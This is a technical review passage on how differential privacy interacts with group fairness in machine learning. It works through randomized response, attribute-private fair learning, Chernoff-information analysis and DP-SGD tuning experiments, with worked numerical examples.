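The formula also cannot be a lower bound on the gap, because it grows without limit as ε approaches zero, while a difference between two rates cannot exceed 100 percentage points. A model that always gives the same answer has a gap of zero at any ε, so a positive lower bound can hold only if the model is required to reach some level of accuracy.

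The mistake affects planning because Watson uses the formula to calculate how many records are needed to keep the gap below a target F. The number is proportional to 1/(ε²pF²). Suppose a group makes up 5% of the data, the target is 5 percentage points and ε = 0.1. Ignoring constants, the formula gives 800,000 records, even without Watson's additional factor for the number of features. The direct calculation, also ignoring constants, gives about 8,000 for sampling error and 4,000 for privacy noise.

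The formula also understates the difference in noise between groups. In an invented example of a model that predicts reoffending, with 5,000 white and 500 Black defendants, Watson puts the smaller group's error at 3.2 times the larger group's. That ratio is right for sampling error, but the privacy noise is 10 times as large in the smaller group's rates as in the larger group's.

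## When only group membership is kept private

A lender may be allowed to use people's incomes and repayment histories but not to learn their race. Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2019) study this case in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*. Their privacy guarantee covers the sensitive attribute but not the features or labels, so two datasets are neighbours if they differ only in one person's group.

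A model trained without the group column satisfies this guarantee at ε = 0, however closely it fits the rest of the data. Privacy alone therefore reduces accuracy only by what the column would have added. The loss is larger when the lender must also keep the gap between groups small, because measuring that gap requires knowing who is in which group.

Earlier researchers had proposed secure multiparty computation, in which a company and a regulator train a model together without seeing each other's data. Jagielski and colleagues object that this doesn't limit what the finished model reveals about the training data. A support vector machine, for example, consists of weighted training records, so if race is one of the features, publishing the model reveals some people's race. DP prevents this, though it doesn't stop anyone from guessing a person's race from a postcode.

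### Adjusting a finished classifier

The simpler algorithm starts with a classifier trained without the group column. It counts the training records with each combination of group, true label and prediction, which gives eight counts when there are two groups. Changing one person's group lowers one count by one and raises another by one, so adding Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to each count gives pure ε-DP. The algorithm then uses the noisy counts to choose how often to approve people in each group, given the classifier's prediction, so that errors are few and both equalized odds gaps stay near a limit γ.

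Let G be the number of groups and L = ln(4G/β). With probability at least 1 − β, privacy raises the error by at most 24GL/(Nε), and the gap exceeds γ by at most

8L/(nε − 4L),

where n is the number of records in the smallest combination of group and label, such as defaulters in the smaller group. With 10,000 records, two groups, ε = 1 and β = 0.05, the error rises by at most 2.4 percentage points. The gap exceeds its limit by at most 8.5 points if n = 500 and 51 points if n = 100. These are worst cases, and at n = 500 the noise typically moves an error rate by about half a point.

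Protecting the whole record would require the same noise on the counts, but it would also require noise in the underlying classifier. The classifier needs no noise when only group membership is private.

The algorithm's error bound is relative to the same adjustment done without noise, which may be far from the best fair classifier. The algorithm also needs each applicant's group at decision time, and the law may forbid using that information. If only a regulator holds it, the regulator would have to take part in every decision.

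### Training with a fairness penalty

The other algorithm needs group membership only during training. It is a game between a Learner, which picks classifiers, and an Auditor, which sets penalties for breaking the fairness limit. In each round the Auditor measures the current classifier's gaps, adds Laplace noise and raises the penalty on any gap that looks too large. The Learner then uses the exponential mechanism to pick a classifier with low penalized error. The final model chooses at random among the classifiers from all the rounds.

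The penalty weights can add up to at most a cap κ. Let q be the share of the data in the smallest combination of group and label, and let d measure the complexity of the classifiers (roughly the number of parameters, for a linear model). Leaving out constants and logarithms, define

s = (1/q) · √(Gd/(Nε)).

The error is then at most 2κs higher than that of the best classifier that respects the limit, and the gap exceeds the limit by at most 1/κ + 2s. A higher cap κ enforces fairness more strictly but reduces accuracy. A smaller ε makes s larger.

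Jagielski and colleagues point out that this trade-off arises only when all three goals are combined. Without privacy, the players can run more rounds until the error term is as small as desired, and the cap affects only the running time. When privacy is required, each round uses some of the privacy budget, so running more rounds means adding more noise to each.

Suppose G = 2, d = 10, q = 0.1 and ε = 1. Keeping both excesses to about 5 points requires κ = 20 and roughly 1.3 billion records. If classifiers can use group membership at decision time, and only false positive rates have to match, κ can be capped at G. Both excesses are then at most 2Gs, and 13 million records are enough. Halving both targets requires 16 times as much data when classifiers can't use group membership and 4 times as much when they can. These are upper bounds for one algorithm, so they don't prove that every private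 learner needs this much data.

### Why using the attribute makes the trade-off milder

A small invented dataset shows the difference. It adapts an example by Jagielski and colleagues that changes a person's features, but here only one person's group changes.

| | Steady income, repaid | Steady income, defaulted | Irregular income, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 1,999 |
| Group B | 1,000 | 10 | 990 |

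The false positive rates of the two groups may differ by at most 1 percentage point. A rule that approves everyone with a steady income wrongly approves 0.05% of group A's defaulters and 1% of group B's, so it is within the limit. Its error rate is 0.28%.

Now move the one steady-income defaulter from A to B. The rates become 0% and 1.1%, which breaks the limit. If the lender's only other rule is to refuse everyone, it has to use that rule 9% of the time, and its error rate jumps to 2.5%. If it can use group membership, it can instead approve exactly the members of group A about 0.1% of the time. The error rate then rises only to 0.35%. (This repair is levelling down, since it works by approving more of A's defaulters.)

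In general, one record can change the lowest achievable error by an amount of order 1/(γN) when the attribute cannot be used, compared with 1/N when it can. The lowest error is therefore harder to estimate privately without the attribute. A learner that only has to output a classifier may face an easier problem, because in this example it could keep the original rule and accept a gap of 1.1 points.

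The algorithms' performance on real data fits the theory. On about 2,000 records of US communities, the simpler algorithm achieved good trade-offs at meaningful values of ε, while the penalty method needed unreasonably large values to do so. Jagielski and colleagues calculate that with ten copies of the dataset, the penalty method would achieve the same trade-off at a tenth of the ε.

### Randomized response

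All of this assumes that someone trustworthy holds the true group labels. Local DP removes that assumption by having each person randomize their own answer before sending it. The standard method is randomized response, in which a person with k possible answers gives the true one with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) and otherwise picks one of the others at random. At ε = 1, 73% of answers are true with two groups and 35% with six.

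*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn uses this method to check its ranking systems for racial bias. About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey with six categories. The system randomizes those answers before combining them with estimates based on surname and location. LinkedIn rejected a design that would have stored the randomized answers because it did not want a lasting table linking members to racial labels, even deliberately false ones.

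Randomized answers make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, of whom 8,000 are in group A and 2,000 in group B, and approves 50% of A and 30% of B. At ε = 1, about 3,614 people report B, but 60% of them are in A. The lender approved 41.9% of the people who report B and 48.3% of those who report A, so the gap appears to be 6.4 points instead of 20.

The lender can undo the blurring because it knows the probabilities. If n people are really in B, the expected number reporting B is 0.731n + 0.269(10,000 − n). Setting this equal to 3,614 gives n = 2,000. The same calculation for the 4,600 approved applicants, of whom about 1,514 report B, gives 600 approvals in B. The recovered approval rate for B is 600/2,000, or 30%.

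The recovered rate is right on average but noisy. The table compares its error with the error when a trusted party adds Laplace noise to the true counts, as in Jagielski and colleagues' simpler algorithm.

| ε | Apparent gap | Typical error in B's rate, randomized response | Typical error in B's rate, trusted party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 points | 26 points | 1.1 points |
| 1 | 6.4 points | 2.5 points | 0.1 points |
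| 3 | 16.4 points | 0.6 points | 0.04 points |

With randomized response, everyone's false answers add to the error in B's rate, including those of the 8,000 people in A. The error therefore depends on the size of the whole population as well as the size of B.

*Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) extends this correction to equalized odds and proves a bound on its error. The bound is very loose. At ε = 1, with 10,000 records, two groups and q = 0.1, it allows an error of about 1,700 percentage points.

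Mozannar and colleagues also warn against treating the randomized attribute as the true one when making decisions. Suppose the lender reverses 11% of its refusals among people who report B, which makes the two reported groups' approval rates equal. The approval rates in the true groups are then 51.5% for A and 35.6% for B, so a gap of 15.8 points remains. To close that gap this way, the lender would have to reverse 53% of those refusals, or 11% of all its decisions. If it knew the true groups, reversing 4% of its decisions would be enough. They therefore correct for the noise when they adjust the decisions.

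### Training on randomized groups

A lender could also train an ordinary model on the randomized group column, without a fairness step. Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi, in *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness* (2023), found that this slightly improves fairness with little loss of accuracy. Their follow-up, *On the Impact of Multi-dimensional Local Differential Privacy on Fairness* (2023), found larger improvements when people randomize several sensitive attributes instead of one.

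Makhlouf, Stefanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy on Fairness*, explain when to expect this. They assume that the model gives each combination of features and group its more common label in the training data, and that it uses people's true groups when making decisions. For example, suppose that among applicants with the same features, repayers outnumber defaulters by 300 in group A, while defaulters outnumber repayers by 60 in group B. A model trained on true groups approves these applicants in A and refuses them in B. At ε = 1, repayers outnumber defaulters among those who report B by 0.731 × (−60) + 0.269 × 300, or about 37, so the model approves applicants in B as well. This happens whenever e^ε is below 300/60, or ε is below about 1.6.

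For people with the same features, the difference between the groups' decisions can therefore disappear but never reverse. The counts determine which group's decision changes. If A's balance were −300 and B's +60, the noise would make the model refuse B instead. Setting ε = 0 is equivalent to deleting the group column, which a lender can do without any privacy mechanism.

The overall gap in approval rates can still reverse when features are related to group. In one synthetic dataset, 88% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 share a feature value. Among people with this value, the model trained on true groups refuses those in group 0 and approves those in group 1. When ε is below about 0.34, the model trained on privatized groups approves both. Group 0's approval rate rises from 6% to 94%, while group 1's stays at 46%. In the experiment, a 39-point gap in favour of group 1 became a 46-point gap in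 favour of group 0. Accuracy, calculated from the dataset's published frequencies, falls from 77% to 67%.

They also prove that randomized response never increases the equal opportunity gap if people with the same features are equally likely to have a positive label in both groups. This result is weaker than it sounds, because under that assumption the more common label for any given features is the same in both groups, so mixing the groups changes no decisions and leaves the gap unchanged.

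On real data, the gap in positive predictions fell from 21 points to 15 on Compas and from 13 to 9 on a law school dataset. The Compas gap narrowed by levelling down. Non-Black defendants received fewer low-risk predictions, and Black defendants received no more than before. On Adult, the positive rate for women rose from 91% to 93% and the rate for men did not change. The results were unstable on German Credit, which violates the assumption behind the theorems on approval rates that one group is never better off than the other, whatever the feature values.

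### The mechanism that hides the most

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, look for the way to randomize reported group membership that most reduces "data unfairness", the difference between the reported groups' shares of positive labels. With two groups, the best mechanism has members of the larger group report a group chosen by a fair coin toss, while members of the smaller group report their true group with probability 1 − e^(−ε)/2, which is 82% at ε = 1.

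If the 50% and 30% in the example are repayment rates, the two mechanisms compare as follows at ε = 1:

| | Randomized response | Optimal mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | 27% | 44% |
| Gap between reported groups | 6.4 points | 4.1 points |
| Typical error in B's recovered rate | 2.5 points | 4.0 points |

Nobody's label has changed, and the true repayment rates still differ by 20 points. The optimal mechanism maximizes the quantity that Mozannar and colleagues treat as a bias to correct, so it makes a real gap harder to detect. It can make decisions fairer only through its effect on the trained model.

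Ghoukasian and Asoodeh do prove a link between data and decisions. Take two datasets with the same group shares, and train a classifier on each. Both classifiers must approve as many people as have positive labels, be equally accurate, and have the smallest demographic parity gap possible at that accuracy. For such a classifier,

error = 2 · π_A · π_B · (data unfairness − demographic parity gap),

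where π_A and π_B are the group shares. Since the errors and shares are equal, the dataset with less unfairness must produce the classifier with the smaller gap.

The theorem does not apply to the paper's own mechanism, though, because the mechanism changes the group shares. In the example, group B makes up 20% of applicants, but 56% of people report being in it. The mechanism inflates the smaller group's share at every positive ε. The theorem also defines each classifier's gap using the groups recorded in that classifier's dataset, which after randomization are not the true groups.

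The experiments are better evidence because they measure gaps between true groups. On the law school data, the optimal mechanism nearly halved the demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps between men and women at larger values of ε, with similar accuracy. On Compas at ε = 1, its demographic parity gap was 24.3 points, compared with 26.8 for an established fairness method with the same accuracy. On German Credit, it was more accurate than another method (76.3% versus 70.4%) and had the same equal opportunity gap, but its average gap in true and false positive rates was 3.4 points larger.

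The comparisons do not include a model trained without the group column. Even as ε grows, the larger group's answers stay completely random, so the mechanism still hides most of the column's information. Deleting the column might therefore reduce the gaps just as much.

### What the whole-record bounds still rule out

Sanyal and colleagues prove their lower bound by comparing datasets in which the same rare subpopulation has different labels. Attribute-only privacy does not limit how differently a learner behaves on those datasets, so the learner can memorize the label of a subpopulation that appears only once. The bound therefore does not apply.

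Part of the impossibility theorem for pure DP still holds when only group membership is private, by an argument original to this reference. Suppose a learner's classifiers ignore group membership. Any assignment of people to groups can be turned into any other by changing one person's group at a time, so under pure DP, a classifier that the learner can output for one assignment can be output for all of them. If that classifier approves some people in the data and refuses others, its demographic parity gap is 100 points under the assignment that puts everyone approved in one group and everyone refused in the other. Such a learner can therefore satisfy demographic parity on its data in every run only if it always gives everyone in the data the same answer.

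Equalized odds also allows a classifier that labels everyone in the data correctly, because it has no gap in error rates however people are assigned to groups. Whole-record privacy rules this classifier out, since labels can change too. The restriction does not apply to Jagielski and colleagues' algorithms because they guarantee fairness only with high probability.

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh conclude that central DP, in which a trusted party holds the data, can harm fairness, and that local DP is a beneficial alternative. But the central DP studies they cite mostly protect whole records, while the local DP studies randomize only sensitive attributes and leave incomes and labels exact. When both methods protect only group membership, the trusted party can measure the gap far more accurately. At ε = 1, the typical error in B's rate is 0.1 points under central DP and 2.5 under local DP.

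## A measure of when added noise widens or narrows the gap

Local DP can also protect people's features, such as income, by adding noise to every record. In *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026), Nichani, Hsu, Chen and Jeong argue that the distribution of the data determines whether this noise harms fairness. They measure how easily a classifier can tell two classes apart in each group, then track how noise changes the difference between the groups. In this section, the gap is the difference between two groups' true positive rates, unless stated otherwise.

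### How separable two classes are

Suppose the features of a group's defaulters have density P₀ and those of its repayers have density P₁. For any u between 0 and 1, the integral

∫ P₀(x)^(1−u) · P₁(x)^u dx

measures how much the two densities overlap. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they do not overlap at all. The Chernoff information C is minus the logarithm of the smallest value that this integral takes as u varies. A larger C means that the classes are easier to separate, and the best possible classifier has an error rate of at most e^(−C).

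If both classes are normally distributed with variance v and their means are a distance s apart, the integral equals exp(−u(1−u)s²/(2v)). This is smallest at u = ½, so

C = s²/(8v).

If half the group repays, the best classifier puts its threshold halfway between the two means. Its false positive and false negative rates are both Φ(−√(2C)). At C = 2, each rate is 2.3%, well below the general bound of 13.5%.

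The Chernoff difference is the absolute difference between two groups' values of C. It describes the data and not any particular model.

### Why unequal separability forces a trade-off

The idea comes from work on fairness without privacy. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, proved that if two groups have different Chernoff information, the best classifier for each group cannot also satisfy equal opportunity. Equalizing the groups then makes the classifier less accurate than it could be for at least one of them. (Their theorem compares the exponents in bounds on the error rates, not the error rates themselves.)

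Their example uses exam scores with a standard deviation of 1. In the worse-off group, unqualified people average 1 and qualified people average 4, so C = 9/8. In the better-off group the averages are 0 and 4, so C = 2. Dutta and colleagues consider two ways to equalize the groups, and the error rates follow from the normal distribution:

| | Thresholds (worse-off / better-off) | Qualified people rejected | Error rate |
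|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each group | 2.5 / 2 | 6.7% / 2.3% | 6.7% / 2.3% |
| Change only the worse-off group's threshold | 2 / 2 | 2.3% / 2.3% | 9.1% / 2.3% |
| Change only the better-off group's threshold | 2.5 / 2.5 | 6.7% / 6.7% | 6.7% / 3.7% |

The last row is an example of levelling down. A better remedy is to collect more information about the worse-off group. In the example, suppose we add a second score on which the group's qualified members average one point more than its unqualified members. C then rises from 9/8 to 5/4, and the group's lowest possible error rate falls from 6.7% to 5.7%. Its error rate under equal opportunity, with the other group's threshold unchanged, falls from 9.1% to 7.3%. Dutta and colleagues prove that extra features raise C whenever they provide information about the label that the existing features do not.

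They also argue that the trade-off may arise because the recorded features reflect the worse-off group's abilities less accurately. If the true average for that group's unqualified members were 0, a threshold of 2 would be both fair and as accurate as possible. This assumes that perfect measurements of ability would separate qualified from unqualified members equally well in both groups.

The theorem by Dutta and colleagues depends only on whether the Chernoff difference is zero. Nichani and colleagues use the size of the difference as a proxy for how much accuracy a lender loses by narrowing the gap.

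### Three ways the difference can respond to noise

Adding independent normal noise with variance η² to every feature leaves the class means where they were and raises the variance from v to v + η². The noisy Chernoff difference between groups A and B is therefore

| s_A²/(8(v_A + η²)) − s_B²/(8(v_B + η²)) |.

Let A be the group whose class means are further apart. Nichani and colleagues prove that the difference behaves in one of three ways as the noise increases:

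1. It rises to a peak and then falls, if v_B/v_A lies between (s_B/s_A)² and s_B/s_A.
2. It falls to zero, rises to a peak and falls again, if v_B/v_A is below (s_B/s_A)².
3. It never rises, in all other cases.

Noise multiplies a group's C by v/(v + η²), so a group whose features vary little loses a larger share of its separability. The difference widens if that group was already less separable and the other group loses little. If that group was more separable, the difference narrows, at least at first.

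The next table shows the paper's three examples. Each arrow shows the change from adding noise with variance 1. The error rates are calculated from C, and the gap equals the difference between them because each group is split evenly between the two classes.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between means, A / B | 16.5 / 3.3 | 5.5 / 2.4 | 5.5 / 1 |
| Standard deviation, A / B | 2.43 / 0.55 | 3 / 0.25 | 0.85 / 0.6 |
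| C in group A | 5.76 → 4.93 | 0.42 → 0.38 | 5.23 → 2.20 |
| C in group B | 4.50 → 1.05 | 11.52 → 0.68 | 0.35 → 0.09 |
| Chernoff difference | 1.3 → 3.9 | 11.1 → 0.3 | 4.9 → 2.1 |
| Error rate in A | 0.03% → 0.08% | 18.0% → 19.2% | 0.06% → 1.8% |
| Error rate in B | 0.1% → 7.4% | 0.0% → 12.2% | 20.2% → 33.4% |
| Gap (points) | 0.1 → 7.3 | 18.0 → 7.0 | 20.2 → 31.6 |

In Case 1, group A keeps 86% of its Chernoff information and group B keeps 23%. The difference between the groups peaks at a noise variance of about 1.1. In Case 2, B starts out almost perfectly separable but keeps only 6%. The difference reaches zero at a variance of about 2, then rises again, but only to 0.13.

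Case 3 shows why the Chernoff difference is a poor guide to the gap. The difference falls by more than half, yet the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 32. The Chernoff difference compares error rates on a logarithmic scale, so it reflects their ratio. A's error rate rises thirtyfold from a tiny starting value while B's rises by two thirds, so the ratio between them shrinks even though B's rate increases by many more percentage points. In Case 1, the gap also keeps growing well after the Chernoff difference has peaked, reaching about 30 points at a noise variance of about 20.

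The measure is a better proxy for how much accuracy is lost by closing the gap. In Case 3, if the groups are equally large, closing the gap by moving only B's threshold lowers overall accuracy by 13.4 points without noise and 6.1 points with it. But if the lender does nothing about the gap, adding noise widens it.

The theorem also has a small error in the case where v_B/v_A is exactly (s_B/s_A)², which makes the two groups equally separable before any noise. The theorem puts this case in the third category, in which the difference never rises, but the proof does not cover it. For example, if s = 2 and v = 1 in A, and s = 1 and v = ¼ in B, both groups have C = ½ and an error rate of 15.9%. Adding noise with a variance of 1 lowers C to 0.25 in A and 0.1 in B, and raises the error rates to 24.0% and 32.7%, which creates a gap of nearly 9 percentage points where there was none.

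### "Fairness for free"

In all three cases, noise lowers C and raises the error rate in both groups. The formula implies this, because η² appears only in the denominators. Even without normal distributions, noise can never raise C, because it replaces each density by an average of shifted copies of itself, and by Hölder's inequality such averaging cannot reduce the overlap integral for any u. The Chernoff difference can therefore narrow only if C falls more for the more separable group, which is levelling down.

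Nichani and colleagues nevertheless say that in Case 2 privacy gives "free fairness". In their plot of the gap against accuracy for various classifiers, the curve for noisy data crosses the curve for exact data, so at some levels of accuracy the noisy data allow a smaller gap. However, only the worse-off group's classifier varies along each curve, while the other group's stays at its most accurate setting. The following calculation for Case 2, with equally large groups, shows how much their result depends on that restriction.

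| | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact features, most accurate thresholds | 82.0% | 100.0% | 91.0% |
| Exact features, only A's threshold moved | 100.0% | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| Noise variance 1, only A's threshold moved | 87.8% | 87.8% | 83.8% |
| Exact features, both thresholds moved | 90.2% | 90.2% | 87.7% |

If the lender can move only A's threshold, noise raises the accuracy of a perfectly fair classifier from 75.0% to 83.8%, because without noise the lender would have to approve almost everyone in A to match B's near-perfect true positive rate. But if the lender moves both thresholds, it gets 87.7% accuracy from the exact features, and a higher true positive rate in both groups than with noise.

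This conclusion holds for any choice of distributions. A lender with exact features could always add the noise itself and then apply the same rule, so noise cannot make possible any combination of accuracy and fairness that was not already possible. Case 2 does show that a lender who has to add noise for privacy may be able to close the remaining gap with little further loss of accuracy, but the noise alone has already lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 84.3%.

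Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to levelling down when the better-off group's loss does not help the worse-off group. This happens in Case 2, although the noise that causes the loss also provides privacy. They propose that fairness rules set a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. In Case 2, noise narrows the gap by 11 points but lowers A's true positive rate from 82.0% to 80.8%, so the most accurate classifier would meet an 81% minimum without noise and miss it with noise.

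### Estimating the measure from data

Real data rarely follow a known distribution, so Nichani and colleagues developed Chernoff Information Neural Estimation (CINE). It rests on rewriting the overlap integral as an average over members of one class:

C = −min over u of log E[(P₁(x)/P₀(x))^u], with x drawn from P₀.

The only unknown is now the ratio of the two densities, which is easier to estimate than either density alone. CINE works as follows:

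1. Construct a continuous path of distributions between P₀ and P₁.
2. Train a neural network to estimate how the log density changes along the path. Neighbouring distributions on the path are similar, which makes each small change easier to learn than the whole ratio at once.
3. Add up the changes to get the log ratio for each record from P₀.
4. Average the ratios raised to the power u, and search for the u that makes the average smallest.

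The search in the last step is easy because the logarithm of the average is a convex function of u, as Nielsen (2022) explains in *Revisiting Chernoff Information with Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families*.

Nichani and colleagues tested CINE with 10,000 records per class. On two-dimensional normal distributions with equal variances, its estimates closely matched the formula. For five-dimensional distributions with unequal variances, they compared CINE with Nielsen's algorithm, which requires knowing that the data are normal, and the two also agreed closely, with and without added noise. The agreement held up to about 20 dimensions. Small errors appeared between 20 and 30, and beyond 30 CINE clearly overestimated C. In a separate test, 1,000 records were enough for a fairly accurate estimate but 500 were not. The estimates were also sensitive to the network's learning rate, and a poor choice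 could make CINE converge to a wrong value.

They also prove that CINE converges to the right answer as the data grow, provided that the density ratio is bounded. The ratio is unbounded for the normal distributions in the tests, so the evidence there is empirical.

They then applied CINE to two mixtures of normal distributions and three real datasets:

| Data | Groups | Task and features | Chernoff difference as noise increases |
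|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture 1 | Synthetic | 2 features | Rises sharply |
| Mixture 2 | Synthetic | 2 features | Falls towards zero |
| MNIST | Digits 3 and 4; digits 7 and 9 | Tell the two digits apart, from images compressed to 2 numbers | Falls steadily |
| Adult | Men and women | Predict income from 6 numerical features | Low and nearly flat |
| HSLS (US school pupils) | White or Asian pupils; other pupils | Predict a maths score in the top half from 5 features | Larger, rises slightly, then falls slightly |

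Mixture 2 resembles Case 2. One group's class centres are 3.7 apart, and each coordinate has a variance of 0.20 to 0.25 within each component of the mixture. The other group's centres are 8.5 apart, with variances of 8 or 9. Adding noise with variance 1 multiplies the first group's variances by five or six but raises the second group's by only about 12%. The first group was easier to classify without noise, so the gap narrows.

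On every dataset, the curves of gap against accuracy became steeper or flatter roughly as the Chernoff difference predicted. But the real datasets provided little variety. The curves hardly changed on Adult and steepened only very slightly on HSLS. The MNIST curves flattened clearly, and the first two overlapped to within their standard deviations. Nichani and colleagues interpret this overlap as a possible sign of free fairness. But the MNIST groups are pairs of digits, and these curves too may look different if both groups' classifiers can change.

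One suggested use of the Chernoff difference is to check whether a privacy method is likely to harm fairness before applying it. For a small dataset, it may be simpler to add noise to a copy of the data, train a classifier for each group and measure the gap directly. A logistic regression on six features takes seconds to train and gives the gap in percentage points, while estimating one density ratio took about 30 minutes on a GPU. But the Chernoff information describes the best possible classifier, not just the one that was trained.

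### From noisy features to ordinary private training

The analysis assumes that the features of the people being classified are noisy. The paper's private training method, however, adds noise only to the training records, which would change almost nothing in the normal examples. The noise has mean zero, so with enough records the best threshold stays halfway between the class means, and the error rates stay the same if new applicants' features are exact. The effects in the table of cases appear only if the lender also uses noisy features to decide on applicants.

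DP-SGD and output perturbation add noise during or after training, and more data reduces its effect. Suppose a trusted party has 100,000 records from each class in each group of Case 1, and limits the values to a range 31 wide, which covers nearly all of them. It could release the class means with enough noise to protect each person's value at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. This noise would move the thresholds by only about 0.001 and hardly change the gap. More data does not reduce the effect of noise added to every applicant's features.

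Finding where on the curve a lender will be also requires converting the noise variance to ε. Nichani and colleagues use the classical formula for the Gaussian mechanism to protect the features (but not the labels). If every input has length at most 1, the formula requires a noise variance of about 94 at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. In Case 1, with values limited to the same range of 31, Balle and Wang's exact condition implies that a noise variance of 1 gives an ε of about 600. For ε = 1, the variance would have to be about 13,000. The error rates would then be 47% in A and 49% in B, so the gap would nearly vanish because both groups' results would be close to guessing, as under very strict privacy in long-tailed data. Nichani and colleagues point out that tighter conversions exist for some kinds of training and do not alter the shape of the curve. These conversions do, however, change where on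 the curve a given ε falls.

The measure also leaves out group size. It assumes that each group has its own classifier and enough data to find the best one, so it cannot explain why DP-SGD lowers accuracy on a digit with few training examples, or how one group's records affect another group through shared parameters.

Finally, the main results assume that half of each group belongs to each class. In the Adult data, about 30% of men and 11% of women have high incomes. If both groups had the same normal distributions within each class, with class means 2 apart and variance 1, the Chernoff difference would be zero at every level of noise. But the most accurate classifier for each group would have a true positive rate of 72% for men and 48% for women, because high incomes are rarer among women, which raises the threshold for predicting one. Adding noise with variance 1 would lower these rates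 to 54% and 22%, so the gap would grow from 24 points to 32 while the Chernoff difference stayed at zero. The paper's appendix gives a version of the Chernoff difference that accounts for class shares.

Results for DP-SGD on Adult also differ from the flat curve that CINE produced. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy at a Price*, trained a small neural network on the dataset at least 1,000 times for each setting and averaged the accuracy gap between men and women. As the noise increased, the gap first widened and then shrank as the predictions approached random guesses. With a clipping threshold of 10, the gap began to widen at an ε of around 1, but with a threshold of 1 it did so only at around 0.1. The two studies used different models and measures of the gap, so neither refutes the other. Still, a flat Chernoff difference does not show that DP-SGD will leave the gap unchanged,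 because the Chernoff calculation includes nothing equivalent to the clipping threshold.

The conference abstract of *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, by Nichani and colleagues, describes the paper as the first principled, data-dependent account of when privacy and fairness align or conflict. Makhlouf and colleagues had already given conditions for when they align or conflict in 2024, for noise on group membership. In 2021, Tran and colleagues had linked the added gap to input lengths and distance from the decision boundary. Nichani and colleagues add an account of noisy features, which is most relevant where people randomize their own data before anyone else sees it.

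## Tests on real datasets and pretrained models

Many experiments that found a large added gap trained the private model with settings that suited a non-private one. DP-SGD often works best with different settings, so poorly chosen settings could explain part of the gap. Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) argued in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy* that they explain most of it.

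### The claim that tuning removes the gap

They used five tabular datasets: Adult, Compas, the law school dataset LSAC, and two sets of US Census survey records on income and employment. On each one they trained a non-private network with the best settings they could find, then trained it again with DP-SGD and the same settings. Finally, they searched a grid of 864 combinations for the best settings for DP-SGD.

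They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Random guessing has an AUC of 50%. The gap in the next table is the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest AUC among groups defined by combinations of sex and race.

| Dataset | Overall AUC, private, reused settings | Overall AUC, private, tuned | Gap, non-private | Gap, private, reused settings | Gap, private, tuned |
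|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.8% | 90.1% | 12.6 | 22.3 | 18.4 |
| ACS Income | 81.6% | 88.2% | 25.5 | 35.0 | 22.3 |
| ACS Employment | 81.1% | 87.0% | 34.0 | 31.3 | 20.7 |
| LSAC | 77.6% | 79.6% | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Compas | 53.5% | 68.6% | 11.6 | 13.0 | 8.2 |

The tuned private model had a smaller AUC gap than the non-private model on three of the five datasets, a smaller demographic parity gap on all five and a smaller equalized odds gap on four. Its overall AUC was within 1.4 points of the non-private model's on every dataset except LSAC, where it was 3.8 points lower. The models with reused settings did worse even though they trained at ε = 27 rather than ε = 5, so the settings mattered more than the amount of noise on these datasets.

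The evidence that tuning removes an added gap is weaker than the table suggests. Demelius and colleagues reanalysed these results and found that DP-SGD with reused settings significantly widened the AUC gap on only two datasets, Adult and ACS Income. Tuning removed the added gap on ACS Income but not on Adult. The same kind of test, applied to the published averages, shows that the tuned private models have significantly larger AUC gaps than the non-private ones on both Adult and LSAC.

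Some of the groups are also tiny. On Adult, the tuned model's equalized odds gap was exactly 80 points in all ten runs, which suggests that one of the extreme groups had only about five relevant people in the test set. If so, changing one prediction would move the gap by 20 points.

### The re-test on six datasets

Demelius and colleagues compared only two groups per dataset, which makes the gaps less erratic. On the employment data, the groups were people with and without difficulty seeing. The gaps here are differences in accuracy, in percentage points. They trained both the reused and the tuned private models at ε = 5. They tried all 384 combinations of private settings on Adult, LSAC and Compas, and a random 150 on the other three datasets.

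| Dataset | Accuracy: non-private / reused / tuned | Gap, non-private | Gap, private, reused settings | Gap, private, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.6% / 84.9% / 85.3% | 11.3 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| LSAC | 85.8% / 82.4% / 83.0% | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 (printed as 9.2) |
| Compas | 65.3% / 54.6% / 64.8% | 4.9 | 11.5 | 2.7 |
| ACS Employment | 83.3% / 83.2% / 83.3% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| CelebA | 96.1% / 93.8% / 94.4% | 5.4 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
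| MNIST | 97.8% / 89.8% / 91.9% | 8.8 | 33.4 | 36.3 |

(The printed LSAC figure contradicts the paper's own finding that tuning narrowed that gap, so it is probably a misplaced decimal point.)

Private training with reused settings lowered overall accuracy on all six datasets and significantly widened the accuracy gap on four: Adult, Compas, CelebA and MNIST. Tuning raised accuracy on all six. It also narrowed the gap on Adult, LSAC and Compas, although private training had not significantly widened the gap on LSAC before tuning. The gap added by private training disappeared only on Compas.

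Compas was also the dataset where the reused settings had worked worst, so tuning fixed a model that had hardly learned anything. On CelebA and MNIST, the private networks had already learned most of the task, and better settings raised overall accuracy without narrowing the small group's accuracy gap. This fits the earlier explanation of why group size matters less in tabular data than in images.

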